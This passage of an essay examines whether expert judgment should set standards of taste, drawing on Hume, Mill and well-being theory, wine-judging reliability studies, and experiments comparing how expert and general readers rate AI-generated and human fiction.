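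This challenge applies even if the expert is right about everything. The images in a story may be stale, but we still need to explain why that should matter to a reader who isn't tired of them. To answer the challenge well, we have to find a relevant difference between the expert and the superintelligence.

### What the expert has that the superintelligence lacks

One difference is that people can learn the expert's standards. A few months of reading flash fiction might be enough for someone to see why an editor is tired of laughter in a jar, whereas no amount of practice would let a human feel the texture of the sphere. The editor's verdict can therefore help predict what the reader would think after reading more, but that is of little use to someone who isn't going to.

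Some standards may not be worth learning either. In an earlier essay, *Friendly And Hostile Analogies For Taste*, Alexander discusses a rule about which window shutters are tacky. Most people had never thought about it and didn't care. Someone who learns the rule may only become annoyed by houses that break it. Alexander argues that if there were good and obvious reasons behind such standards, everyone would share them, but some reasons are obvious only to people who are paying attention. The editor's objection to the ventilator's sigh in a jar was one such reason.

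What people can learn also depends on technology. If surgeons could give us a much finer sense of touch, we could learn to appreciate the sphere, but it would be strange if inventing the operation obliged us to admire spheres. Being able to learn a standard doesn't by itself give us a reason to want it.

That reason might be pleasure. Alexander says the best argument for heeding experts is that they claim to enjoy sophisticated art more than other people enjoy simple art. But he is sceptical, because people with taste spend much of their time criticising one another's art, and because he can't remember enjoying anything as much as his daughter enjoys "Choo Choo Train". Neither point settles the matter. Someone can complain about most films and still be overjoyed by a few, and a toddler's delight may come more from her age than from the song. It would be more informative to follow the same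 adults as they learned about an art form and measure how much they enjoyed simple and difficult works. We would also have to count the simple works they stopped enjoying. John Stuart Mill relied on the judgment of people who know both kinds, but they might not report that loss.

In *Critically acclaimed art is also popular*, the blogger Ozy disputes Alexander's picture of a few connoisseurs surrounded by things everyone else finds ugly. Critics' lists of the greatest films include *The Godfather* and *Singin' in the Rain*, which many ordinary people love. Critics also admire a three-and-a-half-hour film about a housewife, so Ozy thinks they enjoy more kinds of film than other people. These hand-picked examples show that people can develop sophisticated taste without losing their simpler pleasures, though they don't show how closely critics and the public agree overall. *A Matter of Taste*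 treats keeping those simpler pleasures as the condition for benefiting from taste. Being able to appreciate a great film is clearly a gain for a critic who still enjoys popcorn films, but it may be a loss for one who comes to despise them.

Ozy also describes eating risotto at Chez Panisse, a celebrated restaurant in California. Ozy had always liked risotto and found this one far better than any before it, but didn't have the vocabulary to explain why. This is good evidence that experts can make things that non-experts enjoy more. But Ozy noticed the difference at the first bite. If following an editor's standards produces stories that general readers like better, we can learn that from the readers' own judgments, without deferring to the editor. The risotto example therefore doesn't justify following an expert's standards when readers never feel the benefit.

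The most promising reply is that a standard must be connected to something that could be good for a human being. Peter Railton proposed that what is good for a person must have some connection with what that person would find attractive, at least if they were rational and aware. Heathwood explains in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* that this idea is appealing because it is hard to believe we can benefit people by giving them things that will never interest them. The sphere fails Railton's test because no human could find its texture attractive. An editor's standard can pass if the reader would come to value what it protects.

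Railton's test has difficulties too. In *Alienation, Resonance, and Experience in Theories of Well-Being*, Alwood (2023) argues that every theory of well-being has to allow that people can be alienated from their own good, so a person's indifference to something doesn't by itself prove that it isn't good for them. It is also unclear how much we may change a person when we imagine them as "aware". The sphere would pass the test if we could give them new senses, so the test has to be limited to awareness that a human could have.

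We may ignore the texture of the sphere because nothing we care about depends on it. But if the superintelligence warns us that a bridge has a crack too small for any human to find, we should close the bridge, because people could die if it collapsed. An expert's complaint about a wrong dose is like the warning about the bridge. A complaint about a stale image is less serious, but it still matters more than the texture of the sphere, because many readers would eventually tire of the image themselves.

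### Whose preference decides?

Suppose a reader prefers a grief story full of stock images to one without them. There are at least three views on whether this preference makes the first story better for that reader.

The simplest view is that the user's actual preference decides. The economist John Harsanyi held that the ultimate criterion of what is good for a person "can only be his own wants and his own preferences". On this view, an editor can't overrule readers about how to spend their own evenings. But the highest-rated answer isn't always best. As Heathwood explains, standard versions of the theory count a desire as fulfilled if what the person wants actually happens, whether or not they know about it. The woman who visited the wrong village therefore has an unfulfilled desire, even if she gave the chatbot five stars.

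People can also want things that turn out badly. In Heathwood's example, someone longs for cherry pie without knowing they have developed a severe allergy to cherries. Heathwood replies that eating the pie is good in itself but bad overall, because the illness will frustrate many of the person's other desires. Similarly, a user may enjoy hearing that their business plan is brilliant but care much more about keeping their savings. In *The Problem of Defective Desires*, Heathwood also argues that poorly cultivated desires are not a problem for the theory, either because nothing is wrong with them or because the theory can explain what is wrong.

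A more serious problem is that preferences adapt to what is available, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out. If people read only stories full of stock images, they may stop wanting anything else. On this view, more of the same would then serve them well, even if the lack of alternatives had shaped what they wanted.

The second view is that the user's informed preferences are what matter. Sidgwick considered a version of this theory in which the person can fully foresee, in feeling as well as in thought, what it would be like to get what they want. The theory applies easily to the pie and the wrong dose. For the grief stories, we would ask which one the reader would prefer after reading much more fiction.

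But the actual reader hasn't done that reading. The philosopher James Griffin made this objection using the example of caviar, which wouldn't benefit someone who hadn't yet learned to like it. Defenders of informed preferences usually reply that we should ask what the informed person would want for their uninformed self. An informed version of our reader might recommend the plainer pleasures of the first story for now. But Heathwood notes that the informed self might feel only contempt for the uninformed one and wish them ill. If we require the informed self to be benevolent, the theory becomes circular, because it defines a person's good as whatever someone who wants that person's good would choose for them.

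Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider informed preferences only a partial solution. People's preferences change when they learn facts, but also when their values change, for example when they practise an art to appreciate it better. The new values may be no better informed than the old ones. A reader who learns that a dose is wrong has clearly gained information. A reader who comes to dislike laughter in jars may have discovered a fault in the story, or may just have developed different tastes. If only their tastes have changed, their later dislike doesn't show that they are wrong to like the story now.

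The third view is that the standards of a role determine whether a difference counts. We expect a doctor to give the right dose even if the patient would be happy with the wrong one, and an editor to point out a weak ending even if the writer loves it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that AI systems should likewise meet the standards appropriate to their roles, and that everyone with a stake in those standards should negotiate and agree on them.

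Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that much of what developers call preference training already collects judgments of how well answers meet a standard, rather than which answers the raters would want for themselves. Developers often ask paid raters how well an answer follows the instructions, or how truthful or harmless it is. If most raters are insensitive to some kinds of discrimination, the majority can be wrong about whether an answer is harmful. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that in such cases it may be better to choose raters from the people whom the harm would affect most, who also tend to know more about it.

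On this view, we can explain what is wrong with a mistaken dose without imagining an informed patient. But standards can be outdated, or can suit the professionals better than the people they serve. If a superintelligence said its role was to make spheres, we would still need to know how the spheres benefited anyone. We therefore have to judge a role's standards by the reasons people have for wanting someone to fill it.

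A chatbot's role is also less obvious when someone asks it for a story. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose the ideal of a good assistant, which doesn't assume it knows what the user wants, respects the user's values as well as their immediate requests, and takes other people into account. It also admits when a choice is hard and lets the user decide.

A good assistant's response to the two grief stories would depend on why the user wanted one. If they wanted something to read on the train, it could let them enjoy the one with the stock images. If they planned to submit that story to *SmokeLong*, it should warn them that the editors have probably seen those images many times.

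## Whether expert judges can set the standard

An editor's warning about stale images is useful only if the editor perceives something in stories that other readers miss. The editor might instead be following a fashion or guessing. In 1757 the philosopher David Hume tried to explain when some people's judgments of art deserve more weight than others', and how anyone could tell.

### Hume's judges and the key in the barrel

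Hume, in *Of the Standard of Taste*, starts with two beliefs that seem to conflict. The first is that beauty exists only in the mind of the person contemplating a work, so a thousand different feelings about one poem can all be right, while only one of a thousand opinions about a fact can be. The second is that some judgments of taste are absurd, such as the claim that the minor poet John Ogilby was as great as Milton, which Hume compares to saying that a molehill is as high as a mountain.

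Hume's way out begins with Homer, who pleased Athens and Rome and still pleased Paris and London two thousand years later. From such cases Hume infers that certain qualities naturally please human beings, and that people who don't respond to them usually have some defect or obstacle, as a man with a fever misjudges flavours. The standard of taste is the joint verdict of the few judges who are free of these obstacles. They have five marks:

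- **Strong sense:** they can see how the parts of a work fit together and whether it achieves its purpose.
- **Delicacy:** they notice small qualities even when many others surround them.
- **Practice:** they have spent a long time with the art in question, and they look at a work more than once.
- **Comparison:** they know enough good and bad works to tell how much praise one deserves.
- **Freedom from prejudice:** they set aside their friendships and rivalries, and take up the point of view of the audience the work was made for.

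Hume says practice protects a judge from a "florid and superficial" beauty that pleases at first but soon grows tiresome. The complaint about laughter in a jar is very similar.

Hume explains delicacy with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste wine from a large barrel. Both say it is good, but one reports a slight taste of leather and the other a slight taste of iron. Everyone laughs at them until someone empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather thong.

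The key is evidence that doesn't depend on anybody's palate. Even a bystander who could taste neither leather nor iron can see it. It also shows that both men were right, although each missed what the other had tasted. Someone who had only checked whether the two agreed might have dismissed them both. Hume adds that their palates would have been just as good if nobody had emptied the barrel, but they would have found it much harder to convince anyone.

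However, the key proves only that there was leather in the wine. Windsor (2023) points out in *Not Circular* that nothing in the story links the taste of leather to a judgment of the wine's quality. Similarly, a reader who finds the famous novel can prove that the ending of the widow's story is copied, but not that the copying makes the story worse.

For that link, Hume relies on rules of art, which are generalisations about what has pleased people in many countries and ages. A critic shows a doubter such a rule, illustrates it with works the doubter already responds to, and shows that it applies to the disputed work. Windsor imagines two visitors arguing over Caravaggio's paintings. One points out that a disciple's outstretched hand in *The Supper at Emmaus* is too large for its distance, and the other admits to having missed it. But these rules have exceptions, since the same hand might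 not be a fault in a cubist painting.

Hume doesn't expect good judges to agree about everything. A reader may love Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and none of these preferences is a mistake. *The Chief Business of the True Judges in Hume's Standard of Taste* (2024) argues that the judges' joint verdict includes such differences and need not converge. Two excellent editors could therefore disagree about the widow and the village of jars, and this would not show that either lacked taste.

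### Mill's test

In the second chapter of *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill proposed finding out which of two pleasures is better by asking people who know both well. If all or almost all of them clearly prefer one, and wouldn't give it up for any amount of the other, it is the better pleasure. If they disagree, the majority decides. Mill thought it better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied, and he said that a fool would disagree only because he knows just one side of the question.

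Mill's judges compare experiences, so they can tell a newcomer what there is to gain, which Hume's judges don't directly do. But the test works only if they can still enjoy both kinds of pleasure. Mill knew that some people abandon the higher pleasures, and explained that the capacity for them is easily lost if it isn't nourished. People might lose the capacity for simple pleasures too. An editor who has spent twenty years on literary fiction may remember liking stories such as the one about Clara's shadow but no longer be able to enjoy them.

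### Why trust the judges?

Critics have long accused Hume of arguing in a circle, because he seems to define good art as whatever good judges approve of, and good judges as people who approve of good art. The philosopher Peter Kivy replied that we can identify several marks of a good judge without judging any art. For example, we can tell whether someone reasons well from how they handle ordinary facts. Kivy thought we could also infer delicacy of taste from general emotional sensitivity. Windsor rejects this inference because Hume advised people with strong emotions to cultivate taste as a consolation, which suggests that they don't already have it.

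Windsor's own solution is the test of time. Lasting admiration shows which works are good without relying on judges. Rules drawn from those works then show who is qualified to judge, and those judges can assess new works. This breaks the circle, but the test of time is slow and its results sometimes change. Caravaggio was out of favour from the mid-seventeenth century until the early twentieth. A newly generated story has not had time to pass the test, so an editor can judge it only by rules drawn from older works, and those rules may not fit it.

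In 2002 the philosopher Jerrold Levinson asked why an ordinary person, who enjoys other things, should care what Hume's ideal critics enjoy, even if we can identify them. He called this the real problem. His answer starts from masterpieces, which people in many times and places have found exceptionally rewarding. The ideal critics are the people who can appreciate these works fully. If they recommend another work, it is likely to reward us more than what we enjoy now, provided we learn to appreciate it. *A Psychological Interpretation of Hume's Standard of Taste* follows Levinson in treating a standard of taste as a way of predicting which works will please us most.

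Such a prediction is of little use to the reader on the train, who isn't going to study flash fiction, but it gives readers a reason to listen if they are willing to learn. Researchers can also check whether it comes true.

The sociologist Pierre Bourdieu gave a less flattering account of expert taste in *Distinction*, a study of taste in twentieth-century France. As Nguyen summarises it in *Why We Like Things*, our social class determines our tastes, and people cultivate taste largely to master the elite's codes and rise in status. On this view, an editor who winces at laughter in a jar might be showing which circles they belong to. Nguyen finds this view oppressively jaded because it obscures the personal side of taste. For example, Nguyen always orders cardamom pastries because of a former girlfriend who grew up speaking Swedish at home.

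The pastry example shows that taste has sources besides class, but a habit picked up from a girlfriend isn't a perception of quality either. A stronger reply to Bourdieu is that where people learned a standard doesn't settle whether it is sound. Medical students also learn their standards from an elite. Still, Bourdieu's challenge is hard to dismiss by experiment, because the codes of a class can be real features of a text. Experts could consistently spot these features and teach others to do the same, even if the features didn't make the text better for any reader.

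Even a novice who accepts that experts exist has to choose between them when they disagree. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, lists five kinds of evidence a novice can use to choose between two experts: the arguments they give, whether other experts agree with them, appraisals of their expertise (including credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

The arguments are hard to use because many of an expert's statements are "esoteric", which means a novice can't check them. When the former flash fiction editor called an image overused, a newcomer had to take it on trust, but could check the objection about the ventilator without help. Goldman adds that a novice can sometimes judge the exchange itself. If one expert rebuts every point and the other can't answer, the first probably knows more. But quick, smooth answers may only show practice in debating.

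Counting experts can mislead too. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. If an independent expert who is right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions agrees with the guru, the odds that the guru is right go up by a factor of 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. A follower's agreement leaves the odds unchanged, because the follower would have agreed either way. In *When experts disagree*, Coady objects that agreement can sometimes count as evidence even when it isn't independent. One possible example is the agreement of a follower who chose the guru carefully from many candidates, since that choice is some evidence that the guru is reliable.

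Goldman was writing about experts who know truths about a subject. An editor's track record is much harder to define, because there is no agreed list of which stories were good.

### Testing whether experts perceive something real

Researchers can still look for substitutes for the key. Five tests are practical, and each leaves something open even when the expert passes.

| Test | What a researcher does | What a pass leaves open |
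|---|---|---|
| Blind discrimination | Hides the labels and asks the expert to tell items apart | Whether the difference matters |
| Consistency | Presents the same item again without saying so | Whether the expert has a stable prejudice |
| Agreement between strangers | Compares experts who trained separately and haven't conferred | Whether they share a fashion |
| Prediction | Compares verdicts with an outcome the experts didn't influence | Whether that outcome measures quality |
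| Teachability | Trains newcomers and tests them on new items | Whether they learned to value a code |

Failing the consistency test counts most heavily against an expert, because a verdict that changes when the item hasn't must depend on something other than the item. Disagreeing with other experts is less serious, as the two men at the barrel show.

Wine suits these tests because a researcher can pour the same wine three times without the taster knowing, whereas an editor would probably recognise a story they had already read.

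### What happened with wine

*Do More Expensive Wines Taste Better?* (Goldstein, Almenberg and colleagues, 2008) describes blind discrimination tests by Roman Weil. Tasters received three glasses, two of which held the same wine, and had to find the odd one out. They succeeded 41% of the time when the wines came from a good and a bad vintage, and 40% of the time when one was a reserve bottling and the other a regular one. Guessing would succeed 33% of the time. In both experiments the prices differed by about a factor of ten. Tasters who chose correctly were about as likely to prefer the cheaper wine as the more expensive one.

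That last result is weaker than it looks. If a share d of the tasters really perceived the difference and the rest guessed, then

share correct = d + (1 − d)/3,

so a score of 41% means that d was only about 12%. Roughly seven in ten of the correct answers were therefore lucky guesses. Even if everyone who perceived the difference had preferred the better vintage, only about 64% of the people who answered correctly would have done so. The finding counts against a strong preference, but a small experiment could easily fail to tell 64% from 50%.

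Goldstein and colleagues used a much larger sample to see how blind ratings related to price. At 17 tastings in the United States, 506 volunteers tasted 523 wines costing from $1.65 to $150 a bottle, and gave 6,175 ratings from 1 ("Bad") to 4 ("Great"). Neither the tasters nor the people serving knew which wine was which. About 12% of the participants had some wine training, such as a sommelier course, and Goldstein and colleagues counted them as experts. The fitted equations were

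non-experts: rating = 2.337 − 0.048 × ln(price)

experts: rating = 1.889 + 0.090 × ln(price).

The model predicts that non-experts would rate a wine that cost ten times as much about 4 points lower on a 100-point scale, and that experts would rate it about 7 points higher. The difference between the two groups' slopes was statistically significant (p = 0.015). The experts' upward slope was less certain (p = 0.095), so Goldstein and colleagues left open whether experts really prefer expensive wine. The model explained only about 0.5% of the variation in ratings, so price is a very weak predictor of whether a particular person will like a particular bottle.

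This is a discouraging answer to Levinson's question. A person without training who buys expensive wine on an expert's advice shouldn't expect to enjoy it more than cheaper wine. The equations also give some evidence of the loss that Mill's test might miss, because experts rated wines under about $26 lower than non-experts did. But that threshold depends heavily on the sample, and the published coefficients imply one of about $12 when the cheapest and most expensive 10% of the wines are excluded. The experts may also have enjoyed cheap wine as much as non-experts did but marked it more strictly.

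In any case, price is a poor check on tasters' judgment because critics may influence it. Goldstein and colleagues cite a study which found that the critic Robert Parker's ratings raised the price of Bordeaux. Trained tasters who prefer expensive wine may therefore only be agreeing with other critics. The key in Hume's story was an independent check, since the two tasters hadn't put it in the barrel.

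In *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition*, Hodgson (2008) tested how consistently expert judges scored the same wine. From 2005 to 2008, panels of four judges each received 30 wines, including three samples from the same bottle. Between 65 and 70 judges took part each year. Only about 10% of them kept their scores for the identical samples within a single medal group. Another 10% sometimes gave the same wine scores ranging from bronze to gold.

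A judge can use the scale differently on different days and still rank the wines in the same order. A summary from UC Davis describes a study of wine experts that allowed for this by counting a judge as reliable if the low-scoring wines scored low again and the high-scoring wines scored high again. But Hodgson's judges tasted the samples in the same flight, so a day-to-day change in standards can't explain their inconsistency.

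Hodgson also found that judges were more consistent about wines they disliked than about wines they liked. The men at the barrel also detected faults, in a wine that everyone thought good. It is therefore more reasonable to trust a wine panel to reject a bad bottle than to choose between a silver and a gold medal. Experiments on writing are needed to find out whether editors show the same pattern.

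These studies don't show whether tasters can learn to perceive more. Goldstein and colleagues note that wine courses might teach people a new taste or attract people who already had unusual palates. To find out, a researcher could randomly assign volunteers to a course or a waiting list and test both groups afterwards. Art schools have often assumed that such perception can be taught. Nguyen writes that Josef Albers, who taught at the Bauhaus and then Black Mountain College, rejected the idea that art students needed inborn talent and had them criticise one another's work before the teacher spoke.

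### When experts write down their criteria

If experts could state their standards fully, other people could apply them and check the results. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, May 2026) reports how well a language model could imitate nine experts who had scored business proposals generated from patents. Three were researchers in language technology and six worked in the IT industry. They scored each proposal on six qualities, including technical validity, market size and innovativeness. Afterwards they described their professional background, wrote down their criteria and explained their scores for some examples.

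Lin and colleagues then adjusted a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to imitate each expert separately, and counted how often it gave exactly the same score as the expert. Adding an expert's written criteria to a description of their background made the match worse for seven of the nine experts, by about 1 to 4 percentage points for six of them and by 13 for the seventh. The match improved by 2 points for one expert and didn't change for the other. When Lin and colleagues instead left the model unadjusted and put a few proposals with the expert's scores into its instructions, the match improved for all nine.

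Lin and colleagues suggest that the experts relied partly on knowledge they couldn't put into words. They also consider that the experts may have rationalised their scores, since they filled in the questionnaire after scoring. A third possibility is that the model was bad at using the criteria. The adjustment method, AlphaEdit, was designed to change facts stored in a model, and Lin and colleagues tried it on only one small model. The adjusted model matched the experts' innovativeness scores 4% of the time. Random guessing on a five-point scale would match 20% of the time, so the model was probably making a systematic error that had little to do with how well the experts explained themselves.

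A more informative test would be to give one expert's criteria to another person and see whether their scores moved closer together. If they did, the criteria contained usable knowledge that this model had failed to use.

The experts also differed in how easy they were to imitate. Before any adjustment, the model matched one expert 34% of the time and another only 2%. These figures measure only how often the model matched each expert, so two experts it rarely matched might still agree with each other.

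The experts scored some proposals again about three months later. Only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, while 37.5% rose by one point and 25% fell by one. Lin and colleagues give only the percentages, which are all multiples of one eighth, so there may have been as few as eight scores. The one-point changes could reflect either a real change of standards or ordinary indecision between neighbouring scores. Repeating the test after a day as well as after three months would help to distinguish the two.

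Someone who turns an expert's criteria into a rubric should test it before relying on it. The expert can score a fresh set of texts without looking at the rubric, while other people score the same texts with it. If the two sets of scores differ more than the expert's own scores do between two readings, the rubric has left something out or other people are misreading it. Including a few texts scored by the expert as examples in the rubric may help, because an expert who can't define a stale image may still be able to point to one.

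## What expert and general readers prefer in AI fiction

Unlike wine judges, readers of fiction can point to the phrase that bothered them, and other people can look at it too. If trained readers perceive something in stories that general readers miss, researchers should be able to show it by giving both groups the same texts without saying who wrote them.

### An experiment with fifty authors

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) compared the preferences of expert and general readers in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*. The experts were 28 writers from leading American programmes such as the Iowa Writers' Workshop. Nearly all of them held or were studying for a Master of Fine Arts (MFA), the highest American degree in creative writing. The general readers were 516 college-educated people from the United States and Britain, recruited through Prolific, a website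 that pays people to take part in research.

The experts also wrote the human excerpts. For each one, an expert received 20 excerpts from a well-known author, a description of the author's style and an outline of a particular passage, and then wrote up to 450 words in that author's voice. Three experts imitated each of 50 authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Ernest Hemingway, for a total of 150 excerpts. Three language models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) wrote another 150 with only the same instructions as a prompt, and these are the prompted excerpts.

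Chakrabarty and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o for 30 living authors by training it further on each author's complete books. They cut the books into short excerpts and had GPT-4o describe the events in each. They then trained a separate copy of the model for each author to turn these descriptions back into the author's prose, excluding from the training data the passage it would later have to imitate. Each fine-tuned model wrote one excerpt, which was compared with all three human imitations of that author.

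Readers compared one human excerpt with one AI excerpt, shown in random order, and had to choose one. For quality, they chose the excerpt that was better written overall. For style, they also read the author's original passage and chose the excerpt that better captured its voice. Nobody judged their own work. Three experts and about twenty general readers judged each pair on each question, making 10,920 choices in all.

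### What the odds ratios mean

Chakrabarty and colleagues report their results as odds ratios, which are easy to misread here. If an AI excerpt wins with probability p, its ordinary odds of winning are p / (1 − p), so an excerpt that wins 75% of the time has odds of 3 to 1. But the researchers entered every choice in their data twice, once for the AI excerpt and once for the human one, and compared the two sets of odds:

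odds ratio = [p / (1 − p)] ÷ [(1 − p) / p] = [p / (1 − p)]².

The odds ratio is therefore the square of the ordinary odds. An odds ratio of 8.16 has a square root of about 2.86, so the AI excerpt won about 74% of the time, which matches the paper's predicted probabilities. An odds ratio of 0.13 means it won about 27% of the time. Chakrabarty and colleagues report that experts had a six- to eight-fold preference for human writing over prompted AI text, but the experts chose the human excerpt about two and a half times as often as the AI one.

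| AI text | Question | Readers | Odds ratio | AI excerpt chosen | Agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | Quality | Experts | 0.13 | 27% | 0.41 |
| Prompted | Quality | General | 1.82 | 57% | 0.08 |
| Prompted | Style | Experts | 0.16 | 29% | 0.58 |
| Prompted | Style | General | 1.06 | 51% | 0.10 |
| Fine-tuned | Quality | Experts | 1.87 | 58% | 0.67 |
| Fine-tuned | Quality | General | 5.42 | 70% | 0.12 |
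| Fine-tuned | Style | Experts | 8.16 | 74% | 0.54 |
| Fine-tuned | Style | General | 16.65 | 80% | 0.26 |

The experts clearly preferred human writing to prompted AI writing, while general readers leaned towards the AI on quality and had no significant preference on style. Once the models were fine-tuned, both groups preferred the AI on both quality and style. The experts' preference on quality was modest, with a 95% confidence interval from 52% to 64%, but they were much more certain that the fine-tuned models had captured the authors' voices.

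The prompted models also differed considerably. Experts chose Claude's excerpts for quality 43% of the time, close enough to half that chance could explain the gap, but they chose GPT-4o's and Gemini's only 19% of the time. Chakrabarty and colleagues fine-tuned only GPT-4o, so the fairest measure of fine-tuning's effect is the change in that model's results. Its share of the experts' quality choices rose from 19% to 58%, and its share of the general readers' choices rose from 62% to 70%. Even this comparison is imperfect, because the prompted excerpts covered all 50 authors and the fine-tuned ones only 30.

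Experts also agreed with each other more than general readers did. Based on the kappas for the quality of prompted text and how often each group chose the AI, two experts reading the same pair would make the same choice about 77% of the time, compared with about 55% for two general readers. One general reader's preference would therefore be little help in predicting another's, but the group's lean towards AI is still real, since it is an average over 2,850 choices.

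The general readers may have had different tastes, or some may have been careless, although Chakrabarty and colleagues excluded people who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison or used AI to write their explanations.

Several features of the experiment limit what we can conclude from it. The human excerpts were imitations by writers aged 25 to 35, who might have done better in their own voices. The excerpts, at 450 words, are too short to show whether a writer can plan a plot. The researchers also helped the fine-tuned models by replacing excerpts that left out required content or copied the original, and by using GPT-4o to correct grammar and awkward phrasing. There were only 30 fine-tuned excerpts, each used in three pairs, and the main confidence intervals account for repeated judgments by the same reader but not for repeated use of the same excerpt. All the models date from 2024,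 so experts might judge the prompted writing of current models differently.

### Clichés and AI detectors

Chakrabarty and colleagues wanted to know whether the experts disliked prompted text because it read like AI. They ran the excerpts through Pangram, a program that estimates the likelihood that AI wrote a text. It flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts, one of the 30 fine-tuned excerpts and none of the human ones. In the prompted condition, experts were much less likely to choose excerpts with high Pangram scores, while general readers didn't penalise them.

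This adds little to the analysis by authorship, because the detector's score was nearly equivalent to a label for AI or human authorship. Pangram scored nearly every prompted excerpt close to 1 and nearly every human excerpt close to 0. In the statistical models of the experts' quality choices, the effect was −2.01 for the detector's score and −2.02 for AI authorship.

The researchers also tried to explain the association with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the link between two things is explained by a third. They had Claude Opus 4.1 list the clichés in each excerpt. Two of the researchers then separately marked which of these were clichés, and the team kept only the phrases both had marked. An excerpt's cliché density was the percentage of its words that belonged to these phrases.

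In the prompted condition, cliché density accounted for 16.4% of the link between the detector's score and the experts' preferences, or 25.4% together with two other features of style. After fine-tuning, cliché density accounted for 1.3%, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Chakrabarty and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning removed the artificial style rather than disguising it.

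Clichés therefore seem to be part of what the experts disliked, but all three features together leave about three quarters of the link unexplained. The analysis also can't show that clichés caused the dislike. An excerpt full of clichés may also explain its characters' feelings too much, and the experts may have minded that more. The fall to 1.3% is weak evidence too, because the detector flagged only one fine-tuned excerpt, which left little for clichés to explain.

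### The reasons readers gave

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) looked at how the readers explained their choices. This companion study used the same 28 experts, authors and pairs of texts as the first, so its expert results don't independently confirm the first study's. Its percentages differ because it counts each pair once, by majority vote. Experts preferred the human excerpt in 82.7% of the prompted pairs when counted this way, but in only 73% of their individual choices.

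The tastes of experts and general readers did not fully converge after fine-tuning. In the analysis with 516 general readers, 58% of the experts' choices and 70% of the general readers' choices favoured the AI on quality. The companion study, which had 131 general readers with five judging each pair, found no significant difference between the two groups after fine-tuning.

General readers mostly praised writing that flowed well, was well organised or was easy to follow. When they mentioned emotion, they tended to call an excerpt moving or powerful without saying why. One complained about the "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, a novelist known for very long sentences. That is a fair reason not to enjoy the excerpt, but a poor reason to think it doesn't sound like Wallace.

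Experts wrote longer explanations, averaging 126 words to the general readers' 79, and quoted lines more often. They discussed the narrator's point of view, the characters' inner lives, and whether an image suited its setting. Writers have a lot of practice explaining such things, so a longer explanation doesn't prove that they perceived more. Experts independently objecting to the same phrase is better evidence that they did.

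This happened with an imitation of the novelist Tony Tulathimutte. In the passage, a man called Kant emails everyone he knows to say he is gay, gets mild, friendly replies, and feels oddly let down. The prompted GPT-4o compared the email's possible subject lines to tarot cards and the following weeks to an overcooked spaghetti noodle. All three experts preferred the human version. Two objected to the spaghetti and two to the tarot cards. One praised the human excerpt for giving a clearer picture without metaphors.

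When the three experts compared the same human excerpt with the fine-tuned model's version, they all preferred the AI version. They liked its strong, peculiar narrative voice, and one now described the human excerpt as "very distant and expository". The experts' opinion of the human excerpt therefore depended on what they compared it with. A general reader preferred the human excerpt because the AI version was hard to follow.

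These examples show that trained readers can independently notice the same weak image, as we would expect if they were perceiving something in the text. But the researchers picked the examples, so we can't tell from them how often this happens.

Chakrabarty and Dhillon later interviewed 21 of the writers and showed them pairs in which they or another judge had preferred the AI text. One writer was "pretty horrified" and had expected to be better at distinguishing AI writing. Another admitted to looking mainly for readability and worried about having chosen the easier text over the more unusual one. So some experts may sometimes have used much the same standard as the general readers. The interviews covered only pairs in which a judge had preferred the AI text, so they provide little evidence of how the writers judged the AI text they rejected.

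### Two profiles of reader

Earlier experiments produced conflicting results. Porter and Machery (2024) found that general readers often preferred AI-generated poems to those of famous poets such as Shakespeare, while literary experts in other studies strongly favoured human stories. Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025) suggest in *The Reader is the Metric* that such results conflict because readers value different things.

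The researchers combined five existing datasets, covering 1,471 stories and 101 readers, and measured 17 features of each story, such as sentence length, variety of vocabulary, and how much the mood changes. For each reader, they trained a separate model to predict which of two stories that person would rate higher, and recorded which features the model relied on most. They then grouped readers whose models relied on similar features, without using information about who was an expert.

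Marco and colleagues found two groups of readers, which they call "surface-focused" and "holistic". Surface-focused readers were mostly general readers, and their preferences depended on sentence structure, vocabulary and readability. The AI stories they often liked had longer and more complex sentences than the human ones, but scored as easier to read. Holistic readers were mostly critics and professional writers, and their preferences depended more on the range of topics, the rhythm of the sentences and changes of mood. The human stories they favoured were less cheerful on average and had looser connections between neighbouring sentences, perhaps because these readers like working out the connections themselves. Literature students were split between the two groups.

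These profiles fit the explanations that readers gave Chakrabarty and Dhillon. But the experts and general readers in this analysis had mostly read different stories, as four of the datasets show:

| Readers | Human writers | AI models | How often readers preferred AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business students | Ordinary writers | A small fine-tuned model | 57.6% |
| Literature students | Human authors of five stories | Twelve language models | 23.0% |
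| Critics | The novelist Patricio Pron | GPT-4 | 13.1% |
| Critics and writers | Authors published in *The New Yorker* | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 | 2.2% |

The business students compared a model with ordinary writers, while the critics compared models with professionals. Because the groups differed in both expertise and what they read, their different preferences could partly reflect the reading material. Business students might also have preferred *The New Yorker*'s stories, and critics might have liked the small model's plot summaries better than those by ordinary writers. Chakrabarty and colleagues avoided this problem by giving expert and general readers the same pairs.

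### Six stories and many readers

General readers often like AI fiction even when they aren't comparing it with anything. In *Bot or not*, a 2026 paper in *Judgment and Decision Making* co-authored by Deena Weisberg of Villanova University, 1,682 adults each read one of six short stories. People had written three, and ChatGPT had written the other three on similar themes. The researchers told some readers that a person had written their story and others that ChatGPT had, regardless of the true author. Readers rated the AI stories as better and more absorbing, but they also gave higher ratings to stories they believed a person had written.

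The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026) covered the study in August, and Marketplace's *Can you tell the difference between human- and AI-written fiction?* (2026) discussed it in December.

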